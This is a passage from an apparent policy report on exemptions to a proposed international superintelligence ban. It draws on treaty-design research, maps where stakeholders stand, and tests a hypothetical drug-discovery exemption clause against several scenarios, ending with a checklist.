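If membership is the problem, a few strict countries could start alone and admit others later. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in a 1998 article that treaties that start small and grow large tend to become deeper. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates their reasoning with a simplified case in which eleven countries choose a single pollution limit by simple majority. The limit settles near what the sixth-strictest country wants if all eleven join, but near what the third-strictest wants if only the five strictest join.

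Gilligan objects that the result follows from making every country adopt the same limit. In his model, countries bargain over different limits. Without a treaty, four countries would each emit 1 unit and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five cuts the total to about 2.2, while a treaty that excludes the fifth cuts it to about 3.5. The fifth country still emits 1.34 units under the full treaty, but the others make deeper cuts to get its cooperation.

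Gilligan did not test this on a data set, though he cites trade and ozone agreements that fit. His model assumes that nothing happens until every invited country agrees. He points out that the fifth country would do better to stay out if the other four went ahead.

Exemptions can safely vary between countries only below a ceiling that is the same for everyone. Under that ceiling, Japan might take a larger allowance for robotics and Britain a larger one for biology, which would give both a reason to sign. The shared ceiling is needed because a single general model far larger than anyone else's could defeat the whole ban, whereas slightly more pollution from one country does only slightly more harm.

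Other researchers disagree about how often strictness reduces membership. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call the idea "too simple and probably misleading", because a treaty can be deep in one respect and shallow in another. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off appears when a large group founds a trade agreement, because its members want different things. They do not expect it in follow-up agreements. In the model in *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009), a climate treaty can be both deep and universal if governments care enough about the future. None of these studies covers AI, and most are theories about pollution or trade, so they are better at explaining why a government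 might leave than at predicting how many would.

### Flexibility that keeps members in

Most trade agreements have an escape clause, which lets a government suspend a promise for a time without breaking the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) uses a model to explain why. Leaders do not know how hard their industries will press for protection next year. An escape clause lets a government under severe pressure raise its tariff for a while, accept a penalty and then return to compliance, instead of breaking the agreement and facing retaliation. Governments are also more willing to sign, because a bad bargain need not bind them every year.

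The penalty has to be high enough that governments don't use the clause all the time, which would leave the agreement meaning little, but low enough that a government in trouble doesn't leave. Under the GATT, the main post-war trade agreement, a country that used the general escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or accept equivalent retaliation. A country that accused foreign companies of selling below a fair price could protect its industry without compensating anyone, so these complaints became an easier substitute for the escape clause.

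AI exemptions should be about equally hard to get in every category. If an exemption for medicine required forty pages of evidence and one for safety research required two, many medical companies would describe their work as safety research. Each exempt training run could also count against a national compute allowance, much as, under the GATT, a country that raised one trade barrier was expected to lower another.

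A government can lower a tariff again when the pressure passes, but a model trained during an escape period would outlast that period, just as a model trained under an exemption would outlast the exemption. Rosendorff and Milner note that some arms control agreements, such as SALT, have no escape clause, and a superintelligence ban has more in common with those than with a trade deal.

Rosendorff and Milner also expected governments to use expiry dates less than escape clauses, because renegotiating an agreement is more burdensome than suspending part of it. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist, has data that suggest otherwise. She drew a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from those registered with the United Nations. Her working paper *The Continent of International Law* (2009) describes how one group of coders identified the problem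 each agreement was meant to solve and a separate group answered more than 500 questions about its terms.

In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) reports that the typical agreement in the sample has a fixed term, as do over 80 per cent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. The average agreement lets members withdraw but has no escape clause. This does not flatly contradict Rosendorff and Milner's finding, because they were writing about trade agreements and the sample covers many kinds.

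Koremenos explains fixed terms as a kind of insurance. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she finds that governments choose them more often when the future is uncertain and when they dislike risk, and less often when a fixed term would be a burden to them. Her main case in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties waited 25 years to decide how long it should last. Few subjects are as uncertain as AI, so many governments will probably want an end date for the whole ban. Refusing one may lose the support of some of them, even if the treaty has a regular review conference.

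The sample is also somewhat encouraging for drafters who want outside scientists to judge exemptions. International organisations help monitor 63 per cent of the disarmament agreements, compared with less than a quarter of the other security agreements. Governments that negotiate over dangerous weapons are evidently used to outside monitors. But the sample includes only concluded treaties, so it can't show how many talks failed because someone insisted on a monitor.

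### Where the groups stand

Much of the public debate in 2026 has been about whether to restrict advanced AI at all. In the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Presidents Macron of France and Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. This account comes from *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement by the head of the Future of Life Institute.

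While Trump's position holds, no choice of exemptions will bring the United States into a treaty. The drafting matters for winning the support of a later president and of the Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes, so 34 senators can block one.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control, but it also claimed equal rights for all countries to develop and use AI and objected to groups of countries that hold others back. China would therefore probably oppose ceilings that preserved an American lead. It might also ask the United States to end its restrictions on chip exports as a condition of joining. That would be hard to grant, because more chips would make cheating easier.

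Middle powers are divided. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026, in which the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied for the British government. She said that existing regulators oversee most AI systems "at the point of use" and that she could not speculate about new laws. She did not mention a moratorium, but said that Britain's resilience depends on being competitive in AI and pointed to a government unit that is investing more than £500 million in British AI companies.

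The British government favours regulating AI at the point of use, which depends on what a system is for. A capability ceiling ignores a system's purpose, so it would lose more of the government's support than the other devices would. A scientific review body might appeal to the government, since Lloyd praised the country's AI Security Institute for testing more than 30 models and coordinating an international network on AI testing.

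The clearest answer from a company came from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote on 30 November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, and said it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

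Tight ceilings and inspections would address Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would build superintelligence first, and medical exemptions would keep some of the benefits. Neither would change his belief that superintelligence can be safe, which is probably the real disagreement. His public positions may also be a poor guide to Anthropic's lobbying. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy group, agreed with much of the essay but said that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, which did none of what the essay proposed.

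Company leaders are more supportive of testing. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council in September for common model-testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, according to Aguirre. Amodei also supports risk assessments before training, on top of the tests and blocking powers he asked Congress for. A body that set standards would put little burden on these companies, much less than one that could refuse an exemption.

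The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has argued that a ban would slow medical progress. This argument is strong against a ban with no exemptions, but weaker against one that lets laboratories keep training protein models and running the systems they already have. Medicine would then lose only what future general systems might have contributed, which could be very large but which nobody can estimate with confidence. A scientist who expects a general AI system to cure cancer within ten years will think any ceiling gives up too much.

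Campaigners want some AI to continue. Aguirre says that people can build "controllable AI tools" that drive scientific discovery and cure diseases. He asks governments to license AI systems before development and again before release, hold companies and their executives liable, halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. Campaigners disagree about licensing, however. Researchers at the AI Futures Project expect that approving models individually would lead to official approval of dangerous work. A treaty that relied mainly on a licensing panel could therefore lose their support, even if it satisfied Aguirre.

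Legislators who favour a ban have mostly talked about its goal. When Amodei published his essay, Representative Greg Casar answered, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the Sanders-Casar bill would direct the federal government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence worldwide. These legislators would probably accept strict exemptions, but most of their colleagues have not yet supported any ban and would hear objections from local hospitals and universities.

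The table pairs the five devices with these groups. "S" marks an entry based on a public statement or proposal by the group or a prominent member. "I" marks an inference. Even the S entries mostly come from positions on AI rules in general, so applying them to treaty exemptions also requires inference.

| Group | Capability ceiling | Sunset clause | Renewal review | Scientific review body | Voting rules |
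|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US administration | Loses room for its companies to stay ahead (I) | Gains an end date for rivals' exemptions (I) | Loses, since a review resembles the licensing it has ruled out (S) | Loses authority it has refused to cede (S) | Loses if other countries can outvote it (I) |
| China | Loses if limits preserve the American lead, as it claims equal rights to develop AI (S) | Gains an end date for American exemptions (I) | Loses secrecy about its laboratories (I) | Gains an outside check on American claims (I) | Gains from a veto, loses if a majority can end its exemptions (I) |
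| Middle powers | Lose large models of their own, though Britain wants to be competitive (S) | Lose access if a foreign company's exemption lapses (I) | Gain evidence they could not collect alone (I) | Gain influence, especially those with testing institutes (I) | Gain a vote that a council of two denies them (I) |
| AI companies | Lose their next general models, and Amodei rejects a halt (S) | Lose returns on long projects (I) | Lose time, though Amodei backs mandatory safety tests (S) | Gain common test standards, which three company heads want (S) | Lose certainty, since votes can end a permit (I) |
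| Medical and scientific users | Lose the largest biology models (I) | Lose time for long research (I) | Lose staff time, most of all in small laboratories (I) | Gain judges who understand the work (I) | Lose if diplomacy decides their case (I) |
| Campaigners for a ban | Gain a limit that ignores stated purposes (S) | Gain, if the ban itself does not expire (S) | Gain, because the holder has to prove its case (I) | Divided over approving models one by one (S) | Gain a high bar for new exemptions (I) |
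| Legislators | Gain a number to put into law, as in the House bill (S) | Face lobbying before each expiry date (I) | Face anger when a popular project fails (I) | Gain expert advice, which the US bill provides for (S) | Lose control of some national rules (I) |

The ceiling has the most serious opponents, because the American administration, China and the companies could each lose a commercial or military advantage. Medical users would lose too, but the higher limit for biology models would satisfy many of them. No similar concession would satisfy a company that wants to build a larger general model, because the treaty exists to stop that work.

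The sunset clause and the renewal review would annoy more people, but less severely. Researchers would dislike the paperwork and the short terms, but they could still do most of their work. Sunset clauses may appeal to the United States and China, since each would know when the other's exemptions ended.

### What a loose exemption costs

In the table, tight exemptions appear to lose more support than loose ones because companies and laboratories object to a strict rule immediately. A loose rule loses support later, when a rival government starts to suspect that an exempt project is a cover for banned work.

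The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention exempts dangerous germs kept for protective or other peaceful purposes, in amounts that those purposes justify. It sets no fixed limit and has no inspectors. Within about two years of signing, the Soviet Union had set up Biopreparat, which hid a large weapons programme behind civilian pharmaceutical work. The United States suspected a breach for years but could not prove it.

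The loose exemption in the Biological Weapons Convention had sheltered cheating, so negotiators later tried to add inspections. The attempt failed in July 2001, when the United States rejected their draft, partly because it feared that inspections would expose the commercial secrets of its drug and biotechnology companies.

American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, although it opened their factories to foreign inspectors. The convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, and the industry warned that staying out could cost it as much as $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Congress then weakened inspections in the United States by allowing the president to refuse one on security grounds and forbidding inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. Companies will accept strict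 terms if staying outside a treaty costs them more, but legislators may still want concessions.

The fear of cheating also grows with the number of exempt projects. Suppose each large exempt project in a rival country has a 1 per cent chance of being a disguised general model that inspectors miss. The chance that at least one is disguised is about 5 per cent with five such projects and about 18 per cent with twenty. The 1 per cent figure is only an assumption, but a cautious government would make a similar calculation before giving up its own programme. If it found the risk too high, it might leave the treaty, or stay and prepare in secret. Losing either the United States or China in this way would probably damage the treaty more than losing every drug company that supports it.

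A drafter can gain support from industry without losing support from rival governments by offering concessions that rivals care little about. Companies and laboratories want quick decisions, low fees and the right to keep what they discover, none of which worries a foreign government much. The treaty could therefore promise a decision within 60 days or free testing for small laboratories. Rivals would worry a great deal about a higher ceiling, a longer list of exempt fields or more exempt projects.

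Secrecy is harder to compromise on, because a company wants to keep its training code and data from competitors, while a rival government wants its own inspectors to see them. The joint inspections in the MIRI draft would let the United States and China see the methods of each other's companies. Neutral inspectors who faced criminal penalties for leaks would ease the companies' fears, but both governments would have to rely on someone else's findings. The two governments would probably have to settle this before agreeing on any large exemption.

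## A worked example: an exemption for drug-discovery models

Drug discovery is a good test of the five devices because hardly anyone wants to stop it. Even Scher and colleagues would encourage it. To exempt it, a drafter first has to know what kind of AI drug researchers use.

### Specialist models and general planners

Some drug-discovery models are narrow. ESM2, a protein model, reads a protein as a string of amino acids and learns by predicting the ones its developers have hidden. Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Biologists*, point out that ESM2 can score a mutation in a protein it has never seen but cannot score a change in DNA, because its vocabulary contains only amino acids. For the same reason, it can't write software. Such models also learn from less data than large language models do. ESM3's developers used about 771 billion tokens (the units a model reads), roughly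 a twentieth of the 15 trillion used to train the language model Llama 3. Smaller protein models also take little compute to train. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) puts three of them between 9 × 10^20 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which would not have required a report under the MIRI draft.

Researchers increasingly let a general-purpose model decide which specialist tools to use. In one early system, ChemCrow, GPT-4 directed 18 chemistry tools, and AstraZeneca has deployed an agent called ChatInvent, according to *Beyond SMILES* (2026). *El Agente Fármaco* (Müller, Vakili and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system. A chemist types a goal in ordinary language, and a general model picks the tools and launches calculations on a collection of molecules. It then reads a summary of the results and chooses the next step. Specialist programs do the chemistry, such as predicting how tightly a molecule binds to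 a protein.

Müller and colleagues compared three set-ups that used the same OpenAI model, gpt-6-sol, on 22 tasks. Their own set-up, which keeps molecules and results in a database outside the conversation, scored highest on average. The evidence is limited because another OpenAI model did the scoring and the tasks were small and entirely computational. But the improvement came from better software around an unchanged general model, so agents like this one would still work under a ban that lets companies keep running their existing general models. Companies would need an exemption only to train the largest specialist models.

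### An illustrative clause

The clause below is hypothetical, and no government or campaign group has proposed it. It assumes a treaty with 100 parties that forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

> 1. The parties may exempt a named model that a named holder trains to discover medicines.
> 2. The model's total training may not exceed 10^25 FLOP. This ceiling halves every two years unless three-quarters of all parties vote to keep it. One country's exempt training may not exceed 10^26 FLOP a year. The model may learn only from biological and chemical data, excluding data on viruses that infect humans, and may not have, on its own, any dangerous skill listed in the Annex. Expected benefits do not justify an exception to these limits.
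> 3. The exemption ends after two years. The parties may extend it once, for up to two years.
> 4. A holder that wants an extension must apply at least 180 days before the exemption ends. It must prove that it still needs the model, that no system within the ordinary limits meets the standard recorded at the start, and that its safeguards work.
> 5. The Review Body publishes a finding within 90 days of any application. No exemption may begin or continue without a favourable finding.
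> 6. The parties vote within 60 days of the finding. Granting or extending an exemption requires three-quarters of all parties, including the United States and China. A majority of the parties voting may end an exemption early.
> 7. If an application is still pending on the last day, the exemption continues for up to 180 days. When the exemption ends, the holder stops training, may run the model on monitored chips for one year, and then deletes it under inspection. Medicines the holder has discovered stay legal.

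The 10^25 ceiling would allow more than four times the compute of Evo 2. It falls over time to offset better training methods, but can fall more slowly than a ceiling for general systems because the data rule restricts what the model can learn. The national allowance covers ten runs a year at the full ceiling, so a government cannot get around the limit by approving hundreds of projects.

Chemical treaties usually allow exemptions to last five years, but a fixed ceiling could become too loose in that time. OpenAI estimates that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to go from the choice of a biological target to American approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), but much of that time goes on clinical trials, which need no exemption. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) reports that laboratory results on a model's suggestions take weeks to months, so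 a two-year exemption leaves time for several rounds.

The clause sets the renewal deadline at 180 days before expiry because the exemption lasts only two years. Under the EU's 18-month rule, the holder would have to apply after six months, with little to report. The 180 days allow 90 for the review, 60 for the vote and 30 to spare. Inspectors need the 90 days to run smaller systems for comparison, and 90 days is also the upper end of the waiting period that Amodei suggested for new models. The three-quarters vote and the two vetoes apply only to granting or extending an exemption, so they can only keep the list short.

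### Case 1: a protein model needs more compute than the ceiling allows

Suppose a company wants to use 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a protein model for cancer drugs. Paragraph 2 rules this out before the reviewers or the parties consider it. If the compute needed for a given result keeps falling threefold a year, the refusal delays the company by about a year, because by then 10^25 FLOP will achieve the same result.

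But the refusal could be permanent. If restrictions on AI research slowed the improvement to 1.4-fold a year, the compute the company needed and the ceiling would both halve every two years, so the company would never get under the ceiling. Patients might lose a useful drug, with little gain in safety if a model trained only on proteins is safe at that size.

Nobody can be sure that an exempted drug-discovery model is safe, because a biology model can be dangerous without any general ability. Researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for phages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked in the laboratory, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). No published study has yet designed and tested a new human pathogen this way.

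The parties should therefore be able to raise the ceiling for a class of models, such as those trained only on proteins, by the same three-quarters vote after a favourable finding. The higher limit should apply to every holder, so that no company can cite another's special treatment. The same amendment should also require counting the compute a company uses to generate artificial training data, which paragraph 2 omits.

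### Case 2: a general-purpose model presented as a medical tool

OpenAI already sells a model that would test the clause, GPT-Rosalind, which it launched in April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes the model as both "purpose-built" for science and a "frontier reasoning model". OpenAI fine-tuned it for biochemistry, genomics and protein engineering, and its first customers included Amgen and Moderna, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. A later version adds the coding and tool-using abilities of GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* (2026).

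OpenAI had no ban to evade, and the label fairly describes what customers use the model for. But a company that trained a similar model from scratch under the treaty could not get an exemption, because the data rule excludes the ordinary text and code the model would need. It could still adapt an existing general model within the ordinary post-training limit.

The data rule works less well when a developer combines the two kinds of model. Cai and colleagues name three systems (ChatNT, CellWhisperer and BioReason) that feed a biology model's internal representations directly into a language model. The biology model could qualify for an exemption under the clause, which does not cover the combination. An exemption holder could also pass every test with a protein model and then connect it to an agent that plans experiments and orders materials.

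The permit should therefore name every general model that the holder connects to the exempt one, and the reviewers should test them together. Replacing a general model with a newer one would require notice and a new test. The holder could use the exemption to train a small connecting layer, but not to train the general model. Under this rule, chemists would have to use an adapted planner, which would probably be worse than one trained specifically for drug discovery.

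### Case 3: the term ends before the reviewers report

If the reviewers are late, paragraph 7 extends the exemption for up to 180 days, after which it ends even without a decision. The EU's rules on hazardous substances have no such cut-off.

Delays in the EU's RoHS exemption process are partly built into the timetable. Companies need to apply only 18 months before an exemption expires, but the European Commission's *Exemptions Procedure* says a decision usually takes 18 to 24 months. A company that applies on the last permitted day can therefore expect an answer up to six months after the expiry date. For lead in high-temperature solder, the technical study alone ran from October 2020 to February 2022, according to a 2025 document from the Council of the EU. *Factsheet exemption processes in RoHS and ELV* (2024), from the German industry association ZVEI, explains that after some delays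 the new term ran from the date of the decision. In those cases, officials' lateness lengthened the exemption twice.

The illustrative clause allows the same trick because it does not set a start date for an extension. The extension should run from the day the first term ended. The clause also lets a holder keep training during the extra 180 days, which rewards a slow or confusing application. During those days, the holder should be able to run the model but not train it.

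Delay can also hurt a holder. A government that could not win a vote might press the reviewers to delay a review until the 180 days ran out. If the Review Body misses its deadline and the holder has supplied everything requested, the file should go to a reserve panel with 60 days to report. If that panel also fails to report in time, the exemption should still end, but the holder could run the model for another year so that a hospital or laboratory would have time to find an alternative.

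The duty to delete the model also needs more detail. ControlAI's bill lists what a court must order destroyed after a conviction, including partly trained models, training datasets, code and backups. A treaty could borrow the parts that cover models and their copies, but a holder that has broken no rule should keep its laboratory data.

### Case 4: the United States and China disagree on renewal

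Suppose the reviewers support extending the exemption for a Chinese model, and 88 parties vote in favor but the United States votes against. The exemption ends, and the Chinese laboratory stops training. The ban is not weakened, whereas a carve-out under the MIRI draft could have continued through the dispute.

But the American objection might be about tariffs rather than the model, and China could retaliate in kind. If this happened often, laboratories would stop trusting the procedure, and either government might decide it would do better to leave the treaty or work in secret.

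The duty to publish reasons for opposing a favourable finding would help here if the reasons had to rest on the criteria in paragraph 4. If the objection is based on a suspicion of, say, hidden training runs, the other side should get a chance to answer before the vote. Scher and colleagues would give a party 36 hours to acknowledge a concern about compliance and five days to clarify, which would fit easily into the 60 days.

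The treaty could also soften the effect of a lone veto. If the reviewers and three-quarters of the parties supported an extension, the holder could run the unchanged model for a second year before deleting it. A rival would lose little from this, because inspectors can check that nobody has altered the model. Letting 90 of the 100 parties override the veto would be fairer to the laboratory, but it would probably drive away one of the two countries the treaty most needs.

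### Case 5: a pandemic creates an urgent need

In an outbreak, holders could use their exempt models immediately, because vaccines are medicines and running a model on a new virus requires no new vote. Approval to train a new oversized model would take up to 150 days, which is too slow. Moderna gave its first volunteer a Covid vaccine about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. It did not use a model this large, so the need for one may be smaller than it would seem in an emergency.

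The data rule would be a bigger obstacle than the timetable because it forbids training on data about viruses that infect humans. Researchers would ask for that data, which is also the most useful for making a weapon.

The MIRI draft's emergency power would be a poor substitute, because the Director-General could use it to raise the training limit for everyone for 30 days. Based on Scher and colleagues' figures, about 3,900 H100 chips could finish a 10^25 FLOP training run in that time. Models trained in that period would still exist after the old limit returned.

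A narrower paragraph could cover the case:

> 8. In a pandemic, the Review Body may authorise a training run of up to one-quarter of the ceiling by a two-thirds vote. It must decide within ten days. The training data may include the virus and, if the Body publishes its reasons, close relatives. Inspectors hold the model and delete it after 180 days unless the parties exempt it under paragraph 6.

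A quarter of the ceiling is slightly more than Evo 2 needed. A further emergency decision cannot extend the 180 days, so a health agency could not keep its model through repeated easy renewals. The drafter also has to define a pandemic. A majority vote of the parties may be easier to agree on than the obvious trigger, a declaration by the World Health Organization, because the United States left the organization in January 2026. The paragraph's main weakness is that governments would press for more compute and more viruses in a real pandemic, and the reviewers would have ten days to resist them.

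### How the devices affect one another

The exemption's expiry date makes the renewal review effective. Without one, a holder could submit weak evidence and keep the exemption until enough governments organised a vote to revoke it.

The ceiling and the data rule make the reviewers' job manageable by narrowing it to questions such as whether a protein model has learned anything besides biology and whether a smaller model would do. The reviews also help in setting the ceiling, because each comparison with smaller systems shows how fast training methods are improving.

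A supermajority rule can defeat an expiry date if the exemption continues by default. Under the wording "The exemption ends after two years unless three-quarters of the parties extend it", just over a quarter of the parties can end the exemption by refusing to extend it. Under "After two years, the parties may end the exemption by a three-quarters vote", just over a quarter can keep it in force indefinitely. Both versions have a two-year date and the same threshold, so a tired negotiator could easily accept the second.

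The devices also interfere with each other. Shorter terms mean more reviews, and hurried reviewers start copying last year's answers. With 20 exempt models, each reviewed once when it starts and once for its extension, the Review Body would handle about ten cases a year, with two or three open at a time. That is manageable, but the caseload from 200 models would not be. Short terms and a high threshold together also give governments more chances to block a project until they get something they want.

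### A cheaper version

Companies and health ministries would object most to the short term, and few governments would want to vote on every project. A cheaper version could soften the sunset clause and the voting rule by replacing two paragraphs:

> 3. The exemption ends after four years. The parties may extend it for up to four years at a time.
>
> 6. An exemption or extension takes effect 60 days after a favourable finding unless the United States, China or one-third of all parties object.

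The ceiling, the renewal evidence and the Review Body would stay, and adding a new field, such as AI tutors, would still need approval from three-quarters of all parties.

This version leaves the most room for expansion by habit. With no final date and no vote, an exemption could continue for decades as long as the reviewers found in its favour and nobody objected in time. Officials could also stretch "medicines" to include, say, cosmetics or pesticides, since only the reviewers could stop them.

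The problems of relabelled projects and growing capability would also partly return. Inspectors would compare each project's label with its work half as often. If training methods improved threefold a year, they would improve 81-fold in four years, compared with ninefold in two, and the falling ceiling would offset only a small part of that. A holder that retrained its model late in the term could have a much stronger system before anyone reviewed it again. Requiring a review after any retraining would remove most of this risk and add little burden for holders who don't change their models.

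Dropping the ceiling would win over more powerful opponents, but the reviewers would then have to catch every dangerous general system by testing it.

### A checklist for any proposed exemption

The same questions apply to exemptions for driving, weather forecasting or anything else that a government proposes.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Does the work need an exemption? | A smaller system or an existing model would do the job |
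| What limits the system, apart from its purpose? | The text names a field but no number or tested skill |
| What counts towards the limit? | Repeated training runs or artificial data fall outside the count |
| What will the model learn from? | A "medical" model needs large amounts of ordinary text and code |
| What will the holder connect it to? | Reviewers test the model only on its own |
| Could it help someone make a biological weapon? | The data include human viruses, or the holder may release the model |
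| When does the exemption end, and what happens to the model? | There is no final date, or copies may survive it |
| What happens if nobody decides? | The exemption continues |
| Who has to prove the case? | Regulators must show harm before they can refuse |
| Who chooses and pays the evaluators? | The holder does |
| How many votes does each decision take? | Ending the exemption takes as many votes as granting it |
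| Is there an easier way to get the same permission? | An official can use an emergency power or change a definition |
| Can rival governments check it? | They have to rely on the holder's own government |
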